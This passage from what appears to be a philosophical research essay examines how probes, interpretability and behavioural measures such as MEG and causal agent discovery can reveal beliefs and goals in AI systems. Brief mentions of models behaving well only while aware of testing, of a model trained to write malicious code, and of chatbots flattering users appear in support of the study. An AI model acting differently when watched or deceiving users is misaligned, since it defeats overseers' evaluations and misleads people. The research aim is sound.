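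The point about context is right, but it does not favour behaviour over internal evidence, because researchers can run a probe in each of those contexts too. Suppose a model reads an inspection report and has to decide whether a building's lightning rod is properly earthed. Researchers can change the evidence by adding a note that the cable is damaged, or change the stakes by saying that the building is a school instead of an empty barn. If the model believes that the rod is earthed, the internal state should change with the evidence but not with the stakes, even when higher stakes lead the model to recommend a second inspection. If the state also changes with the stakes, it looks more like acceptance.

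In that experiment, behaviour alone would be ambiguous. The model could recommend checking the school's rod because it doubts the rod more, or because it has the same doubt but is more cautious. Asking the model how confident it is might not settle this, since the same caution might shape its answer. The internal measurement also needs a control. A model that ignored the stakes would pass by default, so a steady internal state is informative only if the recommendation changes. Friedman and Duede rightly say that designing suitable data for such a probe would be a research task in itself, but so would designing their behavioural tests.

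Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models that recognise tests are a further problem for a method that puts behaviour first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only after researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, so more test scenarios might just have produced more good behaviour. Internal evidence can show that a model does not distinguish between contexts that look different to researchers, but it cannot replace testing in a wide range of contexts.

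### What it is that believes

People who say "the model believes" may mean any of several things by "the model." *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out four that Chalmers distinguishes. The *model* is the abstract function that the architecture and weights define, and it does not change during a conversation. A *physical instance* is a copy running on particular hardware. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. A *thread* is a series of virtual instances that handle a conversation in turn, as when a company's system passes a hard question from its standard model to a reasoning model.

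In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers to describe the things people converse with as threads, which are virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory. *Where is the Mind?* argues for virtual instances instead, even if a single conversation then involves more than one mind. Internal states give some reason to prefer virtual instances. When a second model takes over a conversation, it processes the same text with different weights. A truth direction fitted on the first model is useless on the second, and the second model's outputs may contradict the first's. The thread view is more natural for promises and plans, which the second model can continue from the text.

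Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if someone can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as that of a system which believes *p*. Interpretationists say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He thinks that models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, but that they lack them on subjects where their behaviour is too unstable to interpret. The term lets engineers discuss whether a coding model thinks it is writing for Linux or Windows without first settling what thought is.

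Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the standard is too easy to meet. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about them, and Congdon feels that the difference between ELIZA and a language model is not just one of degree. Whether ELIZA qualifies depends on the scheme of interpretation. Its supposed curiosity predicts its next question but nothing else, since it never uses the answers to find anything out, so a scheme that requires success on new tasks would exclude it. Congdon is right, however, that quasi-belief only postpones the question of whether the model has real beliefs. The definition of quasi-belief also doesn't mention any internal state, so it can't be used to work out what a lie detector should detect.

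In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They give the example of a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person playing honestly would have had an object in mind from the start. The chatbot only had to produce what such a person might say, so it need not have believed that it had chosen any particular object.

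The same test works on the lightning case, where researchers can regenerate the reassurance a hundred times. If the model outputs "true" fifty times and "false" fifty times, it may not have settled on either, and calling one of the answers a lie would be a mistake. If it always outputs "true" in the reassurance and "false" in the quiz, it has a stable policy that depends on the listener. Regenerating answers cannot show whether the model is flattering the listener or consistently playing a character who believes the saying.

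When a factuality reading flips during a conversation, how to describe the change depends on what we take the believer to be. If it is the weights, they have no settled view on the subject, since the same weights support both readings. If it is the running conversation, its belief has changed, with or without a good reason. If it is the character, the model may have switched to playing a different one. An interpretationist can accept that a character has beliefs if they form a stable pattern. A representationalist can accept this too, but would expect the network to keep track of whose beliefs they are.

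A speaker lies only if that same speaker believes the assertion is false. The probe may show that the network registers the saying as false, and the character the model is playing may sincerely assert that it is true. An actor saying his lines on stage is in a similar position, and we don't call him a liar. The distinction doesn't help a user who trusts the saying and leaves his barn without a lightning rod, so a developer may want to stop the behaviour under either description. But the remedies differ, because training against deception might do little to a model that has taken on the wrong role.

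### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Some recent evidence suggests that networks do mark when they are playing a part. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to talk about. At each layer, they measure how a small change to the activation **h** would change the final layer's activation, at the same word and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts to get a matrix

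*J* = average of ∂**h**(final) / ∂**h**

Multiplying a new activation by *J* and then applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts, which differs from predicting the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five under an instruction to introspect, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

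In the paper, the *J-space* is the part of activation space covered by sparse combinations of these word directions. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but more complex reasoning became much harder. They compare the J-space to the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many processes can read. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

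This is a step towards a thought log, because nobody has to choose the concepts in advance and the readout contains assessments that the model does not state in its output. When the researchers trained a model to write malicious code, the readout included "secretly" and "trick". There is also evidence that models use these representations. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, the model behaved better in the original situations even without the interruption, and words such as "honest" began to appear in the readout. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement.

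When a trained model plays a character other than Claude, "fictional" tends to appear in the readout. A representationalist would hope to find this kind of mark if the network distinguishes what it takes to be true from what it says for a role. It could help decide between Brown, who suspected the chatbot of flattery, and Jones, who thought it was playing a mistaken character. Jones has a better case if "fictional" appears while the chatbot agrees about lightning, and Brown does if the readout shows "wrong" and "flattery" instead.

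The readout still consists of single words. "Lightning", "twice" and "fictional" could mean that the model regards the saying as fiction, the conversation as fiction, or its own agreement as part of a role. Chalmers raises the same problem about *kill* and *humans*. "Fictional" also appears when a model recognises that it is being tested, so the word alone does not show whether the model is playing a role or suspects a test. An activation can also be divided into word directions in more than one way, because there are more words than dimensions and researchers partly choose how many directions may be active at once.

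By design, the method also finds only what a model is disposed to put into words. A state could guide a model's advice about lightning rods without making the model more likely to mention them, and many theories would count that state as a belief. Checking for hidden beliefs therefore still requires truth probes, and the most informative cases would be those where the two methods disagree. Even a clear reading of "fictional" needs to be tested by removing that representation from the model. If the chatbot then corrects the user about lightning, the role was probably suppressing the model's knowledge. If it still agrees with him, the word may only have described the scene.

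## Goals read from behaviour and goals read from inside the network

A chatbot may tell a user that lightning can't strike the same place twice, even though it knows that it can, because it is trying to please the user. This explanation attributes both a belief and a goal to the chatbot. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot tends to agree with the user's last message. To decide between such explanations, some researchers measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, and others look inside the system for states that represent targets and plans.

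### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Dennett held that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps them predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a purely behavioural measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that all actions are equally likely.

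A system can pursue a goal without being perfect at it, so the measure needs a model of an imperfect goal-seeker. Let *U*(*d*, *s*) be the utility that action *d* can be expected to bring in situation *s*. For a single decision, the model chooses *d* with probability

π_β(*d* | *s*) = e^(β*U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ e^(β*U*(*d*′, *s*))

where the sum covers every available action *d*′. If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the model picks the best action more and more reliably. Of all the ways to choose that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. The score for a system's actual behaviour π is

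MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ (ln π_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)) ]

where the average is over what the system really does, the sum covers all its decisions, and *n* is the number of actions available at each one. With a series of decisions, *U* also has to take later choices into account.

Suppose a mouse at a fork can smell which way the cheese is and goes that way 90% of the time. The best-fitting β makes the model do the same, and the score is

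0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The score is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign would distinguish avoidance from pursuit. Scores add up over decisions, so a long task can produce a higher score than a short one. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. A prisoner who longs to escape from a cell with no exit would therefore score 0 for escaping. The score is best read as the amount of evidence that behaviour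 provides for a goal.

### What behaviour leaves open

Two programs could move a simulated mouse in the same way, and get the same score, by different methods. One could search for a route to the cheese, while the other looks up the right move in a table with an entry for every position the cheese can take. An instrumentalist may treat them alike, since "it wants the cheese" predicts both equally well. A realist who thinks that pursuing a goal requires representing it would say that only the first program might be pursuing one.

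The difference also matters to an instrumentalist who cares about new cases, because the table has no entry for a cheese placed somewhere unexpected. MEG covers only the situations a system actually gets into. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical systems can receive very different scores if their first moves lead them to different places. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had already used interventions in their causal definition of an agent.

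Behaviour can also fit a goal that nobody intended. MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and enlarged the goal region from one square to four along each of two edges. As the intended goal became easier to reach, the best policies scored lower for it, because success was weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a preference for those squares predicted their behaviour better than the goal they were optimising.

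Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. People monitoring the system therefore don't have to wait a week for evidence, but they can't tell from the score alone whether it wants tomorrow's outcome for its own sake.

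Finally, researchers have to choose which outcomes the utility function is about. If it can be about the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us very little. But if researchers leave out the variable that the system's goal is actually about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering a network could in principle show which variables matter, although in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

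### Moving the cheese inside a network

An early attempt to find a goal inside a network used one that steers a mouse through a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied its choices at the points where the two routes separate. Using only three distances, they correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, while always guessing that it would was correct in 71.4%.

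Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 grids, called channels, whose cells correspond roughly to positions in the maze. In 11 of these channels, activations were high where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the replacements came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, the preferred move changed in only 11%.

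Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, but squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location. These results do not suggest that the network keeps its goal in one replaceable slot, a possibility that matters for some arguments about AI risk.

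Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the edits would have the same effect if the channels only recorded where the cheese is. Similarly, convincing a person who is looking for her keys that they are in the kitchen can send her there without changing what she wants. To change the network's goal in this sense, an edit would have to make it head for something else while leaving its record of the cheese's location intact. It is fairly clear which channels carry the representation and how they affect behaviour, but not whether the representation is a goal or a belief about where the cheese is.

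### Plans in a Sokoban player

Later researchers looked for plans, which are easier to tell apart from a record of the surroundings. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The paper counts a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

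Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second probe predicted the player's path. Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square, yet both did far better than similar probes given the board itself. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows.

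To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short path and a long one, where the network normally took the short path. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short path and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The player then took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. Diverting a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, and random vectors again did much worse. In the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan changes along with the behaviour.

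The plans also improved with time. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the routes they decoded predicted its later moves more accurately. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as the probes began to work well. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the network replaces a promising but flawed route with one that works.

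In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could explain those examples. In a separately trained network of the same design, they could read the plan without a probe, because individual channels stood for moves in particular directions. When they erased the memory of the 59 channels that carried plans, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 of the plan channels at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not due only to the number of channels erased.

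The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They encode how each move changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can develop. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar weights in four other networks they trained from different starting points.

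All this is good evidence that the network is not a lookup table. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, but after Taufeeque and colleagues made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40×40 level. A table of familiar positions could not have been adapted in this way. The network may also rely on shortcuts, since some channels seem to support quick rules for choosing a move.

The goal is harder to locate. The activations contain the plan and the locations of the targets, but the tendency to get boxes onto targets seems to lie in the weights, which start routes at the targets on every level. In Chalmers's terms, the plan would be an occurrent state and the goal a standing one. Researchers might search this network's activations for a direction meaning "I want the boxes on the targets" and find nothing, although the network plainly works towards that result.

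### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of method to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal. It chose one move at a time and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers could calculate the best moves exactly, so they knew which of the model's moves were mistakes.

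The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of particular layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model also sometimes picked up useless keys. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since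 it explained how keys open doors and included an example grid with both.

To study the model's internals, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what was in each square from activations just before the model began its written reasoning. A probe with a hidden layer was correct about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on eleven-by-eleven grids, where a linear probe was correct 39.1% of the time. The better probe often missed walls. It found 83% to 99% of goal squares and 72% to 100% of the model's own positions, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring squares. Its best guess for each was on average less than two steps away.

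Arghal and colleagues call the result a cognitive map and treat it as the model's beliefs about the grid. The large gap between the two probes is a reason for caution, as it was with Othello-GPT. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the layout and towards the next move.

They then tested whether the model's moves made sense on its own map, since a wrong move may come from a mistaken map rather than a different goal. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map.

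| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from the model's poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The table gives this only limited support. If the map guided the model's moves, it should predict them better than the real grid does, but it doesn't at any grid size. Their other figures imply that on the smallest grids, roughly 8.6% of moves were optimal only on the real grid and 1.3% only on the map. On the largest grids, each share was about 13%. The most likely explanation is that the probe loses detail that the model has. In that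 case, some of the "false beliefs" used to explain the model's mistakes may be the probe's errors.

Some mistakes would also look optimal on the decoded map by chance. Two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal on an open grid, while usually only one does in a maze, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right on an open grid. On grids with few walls, 88.4% of mistakes were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 37.4% in the densest mazes, where the model made most mistakes. Allowing several candidate positions for the model and the goal made the decoded maps fit better than the real grid, but it also let more moves count as optimal. A useful control would be to swap in the map decoded from another grid with the same walls and count how many mistakes are optimal on it.

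The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. Their best decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned and 41.5% of the time before, compared with 25% for guessing. For getting the first five moves all right, activations from before the reasoning did better than those from after it, at 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This baseline is too easy to beat, though, because paths on a grid contain many repeated moves, and a decoder could score well above it by learning to predict straight lines.

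The study provides little causal evidence. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying at all layers at once always changed it, but doing this for the text that describes the grid is close to showing the model the other grid. Arghal and colleagues say that establishing causal links remains an open challenge. The Sokoban studies support realism much more strongly, because the researchers changed a plan and the player followed the new one.

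Probes could be most useful for explaining the model's detours to useless keys. If its activations represented a locked door that was not there, fetching the key would be a sensible step based on a false belief. If they represented the grid correctly, it would seem more likely that something besides the assigned goal was drawing the model to keys. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but a clearer prompt might correct it only in the first.

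### Whether an agent's goals have to fit together

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that realists have neglected how a system's goals relate to each other, as when a system seeks keys as well as its assigned goal. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025), he argues that an account of what makes an AI system an agent should require some coherence among its goals.

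In an April 2026 summary of the paper, Shea distinguishes *outcome-directedness* from *goal-directedness*. A system is outcome-directed if its behaviour shows a pattern of bringing about certain outcomes, whatever produces that pattern. It is goal-directed if it has real internal representations of goals and uses them to decide what to do. In these terms, maximum entropy goal-directedness measures outcome-directedness, despite its name, and the Sokoban studies provide evidence of goal-directedness.

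When goals are read from behaviour, any outcome-directed system also counts as coherent, because an interpreter can only attribute goals that make sense of the behaviour as a whole. Suppose a robot has two planning modules, one for reaching the cheese and one for reaching the corner, and tosses a coin at each fork to decide which module takes over. When the cheese is to the left and the corner to the right, it goes left half the time. Its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is 0 for any utility function over the two destinations, although each module plans perfectly. If the cheese module won 70% of the tosses, the score would still be only about 0.08 nats. A realist who looked inside the robot would find two goals, each represented and each driving behaviour, and would not need them to fit together.

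Shea thinks the realist would miss something about agency. In his example, he is at a buffet and wants both to eat and to have his friends think well of him, so he doesn't gorge himself. If he gave up food for status at one moment and status for food the next, he would undermine both goals, however well he planned each step. A system therefore needs a fairly consistent way to trade its goals off against each other. He adds that this need grows as planning becomes more sophisticated, because there are more ways for one part of a system to undo the work of another.

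He treats coherence as a matter of degree and as only one dimension of agency, which helps him avoid the objection that people are often incoherent but still count as agents. He claims that better mechanisms for coherence make a system more of an agent, as do better mechanisms for representing goals and working out how to achieve them. He does not take a side between realism and instrumentalism. A reader's comment on the summary suggests that realists still have to explain how states that get their content one at a time come to form a coherent system.

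The maze network shows how coherence might be tested. It sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, and the distances partly predicted which. If the network weighed its goals against the effort of reaching them, its choice would depend on the number of steps to the cheese. But Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese also mattered, even after they accounted for the number of steps. The network was drawn to cheese just behind a wall even though the path to it was long. This looks more like being distracted by something nearby than like weighing one goal against another.

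Coherence matters more for some purposes than for others. Anyone assessing whether a system could carry out a project over several months has good reason to ask whether its goals fit together. But if the aim is to stop a coding assistant from deleting files, any state that reliably leads to deletions matters, even if the assistant later restores half the files.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

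Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either behaviour or internal states. In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the formal model chosen to describe it.

Rajcic and Søgaard's first objections concern extreme cases. In a grid without cheese, no strategy is better than any other at getting cheese, so we cannot tell wandering about from seeking cheese. The same problem arises with a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and with a mouse that wants to reach a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. They take the first case to show that the definition counts any agent as directed towards anything outside its influence. But the formula gives 0 in all three cases, because assuming the agent has the goal predicts its behaviour no better than a random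 guess does. The cases therefore show that MEG can miss goals, as it does with the prisoner, but they don't show that it finds goals everywhere.

It is harder to tell how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or something to eat now but not later. More generally, a goal is difficult to distinguish from the same goal with one more condition attached. Experimenters can rule out some candidates by changing the situation, for example by offering cream cheese, but they can never try every variation.

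Internal evidence can help identify a network's goal, up to a point. If the cheese-tracking channels in the maze network also responded to other yellow objects, that would suggest a broader target than cheese, and researchers could check this without watching the mouse run through thousands of mazes. But some distinctions between goals may make no difference to anything in the network or anything it would do. There is then probably no fact about which of those goals it has, just as there may be no fact about whether a frog is after flies or small dark flying food. This makes the goal indeterminate, but it doesn't make the goal depend on the observer.

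Rajcic and Søgaard raise two problems with using internal evidence to identify goals. The same goal can be implemented in many ways, so findings from probing one system may not apply to another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches only for something yellow may in fact be searching for cheese, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus whether she knows it or not.

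To support the point about many implementations, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, though they concede that the probe may be at fault. The experiment also differs importantly from the successful studies, which recorded one network's activations on known inputs and then edited them. This probe had to find a common code in the raw weights of many networks. Networks that sort points into two groups are also not very good examples of goal-seekers.

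The Sokoban results are a better guide to how much variation between networks matters. The plan channels differed between networks, so a list of channel numbers from one would not have worked for another. But Taufeeque and colleagues could find the plan channels in each network by checking which channels predicted the player's later moves. Researchers can therefore look for the same causal role in each network without assuming that the same channels fill it.

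Internal evidence does not resolve the point about Venus, which is the same problem as the one about the longitude of Reno. If goals have contents, every dispute about content also applies to goals, so a realist needs a theory of content as well as a probe.

A further objection comes from neuroscience. Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in the brains of mice that track the animal's progress through a task rather than the goal itself. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that researchers looking for a representation of a particular goal may not find one. This is a good reason to also look for representations of other things, such as progress, plans or the distance to the goal. Arghal and colleagues decoded that distance from GPT-OSS-20B with an average error of about three steps. But the mouse study itself used internal evidence, so it doesn't count against looking inside the network.

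Rajcic and Søgaard's general conclusion partly conflates being relative to a question with being a matter of opinion. A MEG score depends on which outcomes researchers choose to consider, much as an object's speed depends on what it is measured against, but everyone who calculates the score correctly for the same outcomes gets the same answer. A realist may still be dissatisfied, since a system's goals are supposed to be its own, whatever researchers ask about it. Experiments like those on Sokoban can reduce the dependence on researchers' choices by showing which variables the network's own computation uses.

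Goals are harder to measure when there is more than one agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best action depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly say that a model's failure to measure something may show only that the model is inadequate, so this difficulty is no evidence that the mice lack goals.

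Rajcic and Søgaard propose to stop looking for goals as internal causes and instead observe AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents. Researchers would record whether a behaviour persists when circumstances change and whether it respects social norms, without attributing intentions. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that no one had thought to test for. Because the method still relies on behaviour, it may not distinguish a planner from a large enough lookup table. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation is informative only if it resembles the conditions in which people will later use the system. The system must also believe the simulation is real, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did not in its tests.

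## Causal models that decide what counts as an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would charge another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. Someone who saw only the blocked pipe could still describe the rock as trying to stop the water.

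This definition is behavioural, like maximum entropy goal-directedness, so applying it doesn't require looking inside the system. But it depends on what the system would do after an intervention, as well as on what it does.

### Decisions in a causal diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of variable. Chance nodes represent facts about the environment, decision nodes represent choices, and utility nodes represent what the decision-maker is trying to maximize. An arrow into a chance or utility node means causal influence. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the decision-maker knows that variable's value when choosing. Every node except a decision has an equation for how it depends on its causes. The decision-maker supplies the equation for a decision node by choosing a policy.

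Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (*D*), which affects where it ends up (*X*), which affects whether it gets the cheese (*U*). There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of cheese is

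0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30.

The diagram is *D* → *X* → *U*, with *D* labelled a decision and *U* a utility. People who draw such diagrams usually assume those labels. To test them, Kenton and colleagues use a *mechanised causal graph*, which pairs each variable with a second one that records how the first depends on its causes. Here *M*(*D*) is the mouse's policy, *M*(*X*) is the slipperiness of the ice, and *M*(*U*) is where the cheese tends to be.

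The added variables can also have arrows between them. If the cheese moves mostly to the left and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse will start going left, so there is an arrow from *M*(*U*) to *M*(*D*). Ordinary physical processes don't usually behave like this. For example, air gets colder with altitude in the same way whether most people live in valleys or on mountains.

Whether the mouse can adapt depends on which kind of variable the experimenters change. If they push the mouse to the left on one trial, they change *X*, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. If they replace the ice for every trial, they change *M*(*X*), and the mouse can learn from earlier trials and adjust its policy.

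### Finding the mouse by experiment

The discovery procedure starts from the variables alone, without labels.

1. The experimenters hold everything else fixed, change one variable, and see which others respond. With the cheese mostly on the right, they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, and it starts going left. They restore the ice, move the cheese, and the mouse again starts going left. Its policy therefore responds to both *M*(*X*) and *M*(*U*).
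2. They check whether the mouse responds to a variable for its own sake. To test position, they hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. It stops caring how slippery the ice is, so position was only a means. *U* has no further effects to remove, so the response to the cheese passes this check.
3. They check whether the mouse responds because of what its choice brings about. They put it on a conveyor belt that carries it to a random side whichever way it turns. It then stops responding to where the cheese is.

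An arrow is *terminal* if it passes the second and third checks. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. The only terminal arrow here runs from *M*(*U*) to *M*(*D*), so the procedure labels *D* a decision, *U* a utility and *X* a chance variable.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right diagram if agents choose optimally in every situation, break ties consistently, and can respond to each change. The proof also assumes that only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows into them. This last assumption rules out false positives by stipulation, so the proof cannot show that everything which adapts in this way is an agent. For example, if the trees that moths rest on get darker, the population's wing colours will change over generations, because colour affects which moths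 birds eat. By this test, the population makes a decision about wing colour. The theorem does not address whether that is correct, so anyone who finds it absurd has to reject the definition.

A negative result can also be ambiguous. If the ice changes and the mouse still goes right, it may not be an agent, or it may not have noticed the change. Kenton and colleagues write that agents would act differently if they "knew" (their quotation marks) that the world had changed, and they use repeated trials to avoid relying on knowledge. That works for systems that learn from repetition. For other systems, experimenters need another way to inform them of the change.

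The extra variables can reveal mistakes in the simpler diagrams. An earlier analysis proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to extreme content, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent. The original diagram looks the same whether or not the model's predictions depend on how people react.

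### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

The labels depend on which variables the experimenters include. Kenton and colleagues show this with an example whose variables are the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
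| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three are reasonable. Someone designed the blueprint to get correct readings, someone decided to produce a certain kind of thermometer, and someone chose a blueprint that would produce it. They don't contradict each other, because the mechanism for the thermometer differs between the models. It is the way a factory turns blueprints into thermometers, and it also covers the designer's work if the model leaves out the blueprint.

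Even the number of agents can change with the diagram's level of detail. In *actor-critic* learning, one component (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) picks the action with the best prediction. A detailed diagram has two agents, since the critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims to follow the predictions. A diagram with fewer variables has a single agent that aims at reward. The procedure also wrongly attributes all decisions to one agent when a robot and a person share exactly the same utility. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error and hope to fix it.

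Modellers also choose whether to include the process that made the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy will not adapt to a change in what its actions do, but training with that change in place would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

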